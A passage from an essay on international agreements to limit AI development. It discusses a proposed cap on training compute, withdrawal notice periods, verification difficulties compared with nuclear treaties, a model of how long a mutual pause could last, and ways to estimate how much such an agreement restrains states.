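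Finke considers a milder agreement, in which NATO members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could still improve their methods and data. He assumes that signatories could not switch off one another's computers, so their main reason to comply would be reputation. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the cap. He also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken.

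A four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement is close to the Seabed Treaty's three months, but it would matter far more. No superpower was likely to put missiles on the seabed three months after leaving that treaty, whereas a country that left an AI agreement could restart training immediately. A short notice period may persuade more governments to sign, but it also makes the agreement easier to abandon when its restrictions become a burden.

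Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder than it was for most nuclear agreements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No equivalent measurement can reveal a dangerous AI system in advance. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left. Most proposals for deep agreements concentrate on chips and data centres because they are easier to count.

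*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. In the model, two countries stop advancing their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the weaker country cheated, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there would be less and less left to copy. The stronger country could use that time to discover the cheating and respond. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so by the end of the second year catching up would take only 5.74 months.

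As the time for a response shrinks, each country needs closer monitoring to deter the other. Gan assumes that neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In his main example, they reach this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the weaker country could catch up in 6.89 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

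Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. They are still a useful warning for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause by the United States and China, because even the longest of these periods is only a little over half that long. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit lasted for decades without inspection because cheating offered so little, whereas in Gan's model the reward for cheating comes sooner with every month that the agreement lasts.

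### How to estimate its depth

Existing demand for AI makes an agreement harder to reach, but it also makes it easier to estimate how much the agreement changes what states do. AI training has a starting level and a trend to compare with what states do under an agreement, whereas bombs in orbit had neither before the treaty.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 100 units of computing power, the size of the largest run at the time. If runs would otherwise have doubled every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes for computing power, the largest would have reached 1,600 units after two years, so the agreement's depth would be 1,500. If an electricity shortage would have slowed growth to one doubling a year, the largest run would have used 400 units and the depth would be 300. An inspector would find the same 100 units in both cases. The estimate of depth therefore depends heavily on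 what would have slowed the technology without an agreement.

Researchers could improve the estimate by recording budgets, chip orders and plans for data centres before talks begin. Once a government expects a limit, it may exaggerate its plans to bargain for a higher one, or cut spending early and make the agreement look unnecessary. Share prices would provide further evidence, although no such market existed for lunar bases. If a cap on training were likely to restrain companies, chip makers' share prices should fall when governments unexpectedly announce it.

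It would also be necessary to measure what the agreement was meant to limit. Under Finke's cap, companies might put the money they saved into better methods and produce models almost as capable as before. The agreement would then restrict computing power substantially but capability very little, much as the test ban ended explosions in the atmosphere but let nuclear weapons development continue through underground tests.

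These methods fail for promises about uses of AI that nobody has yet adopted, such as automatic nuclear launches, just as they failed for orbital bombs. Historians will again need documents that show what officials wanted and why they held back. Governments could help by recording, when they sign, which options their armed forces had studied and which they had asked to keep. The Joint Chiefs' written objections from 1962 to 1969 are some of the best evidence about the space and seabed bans.
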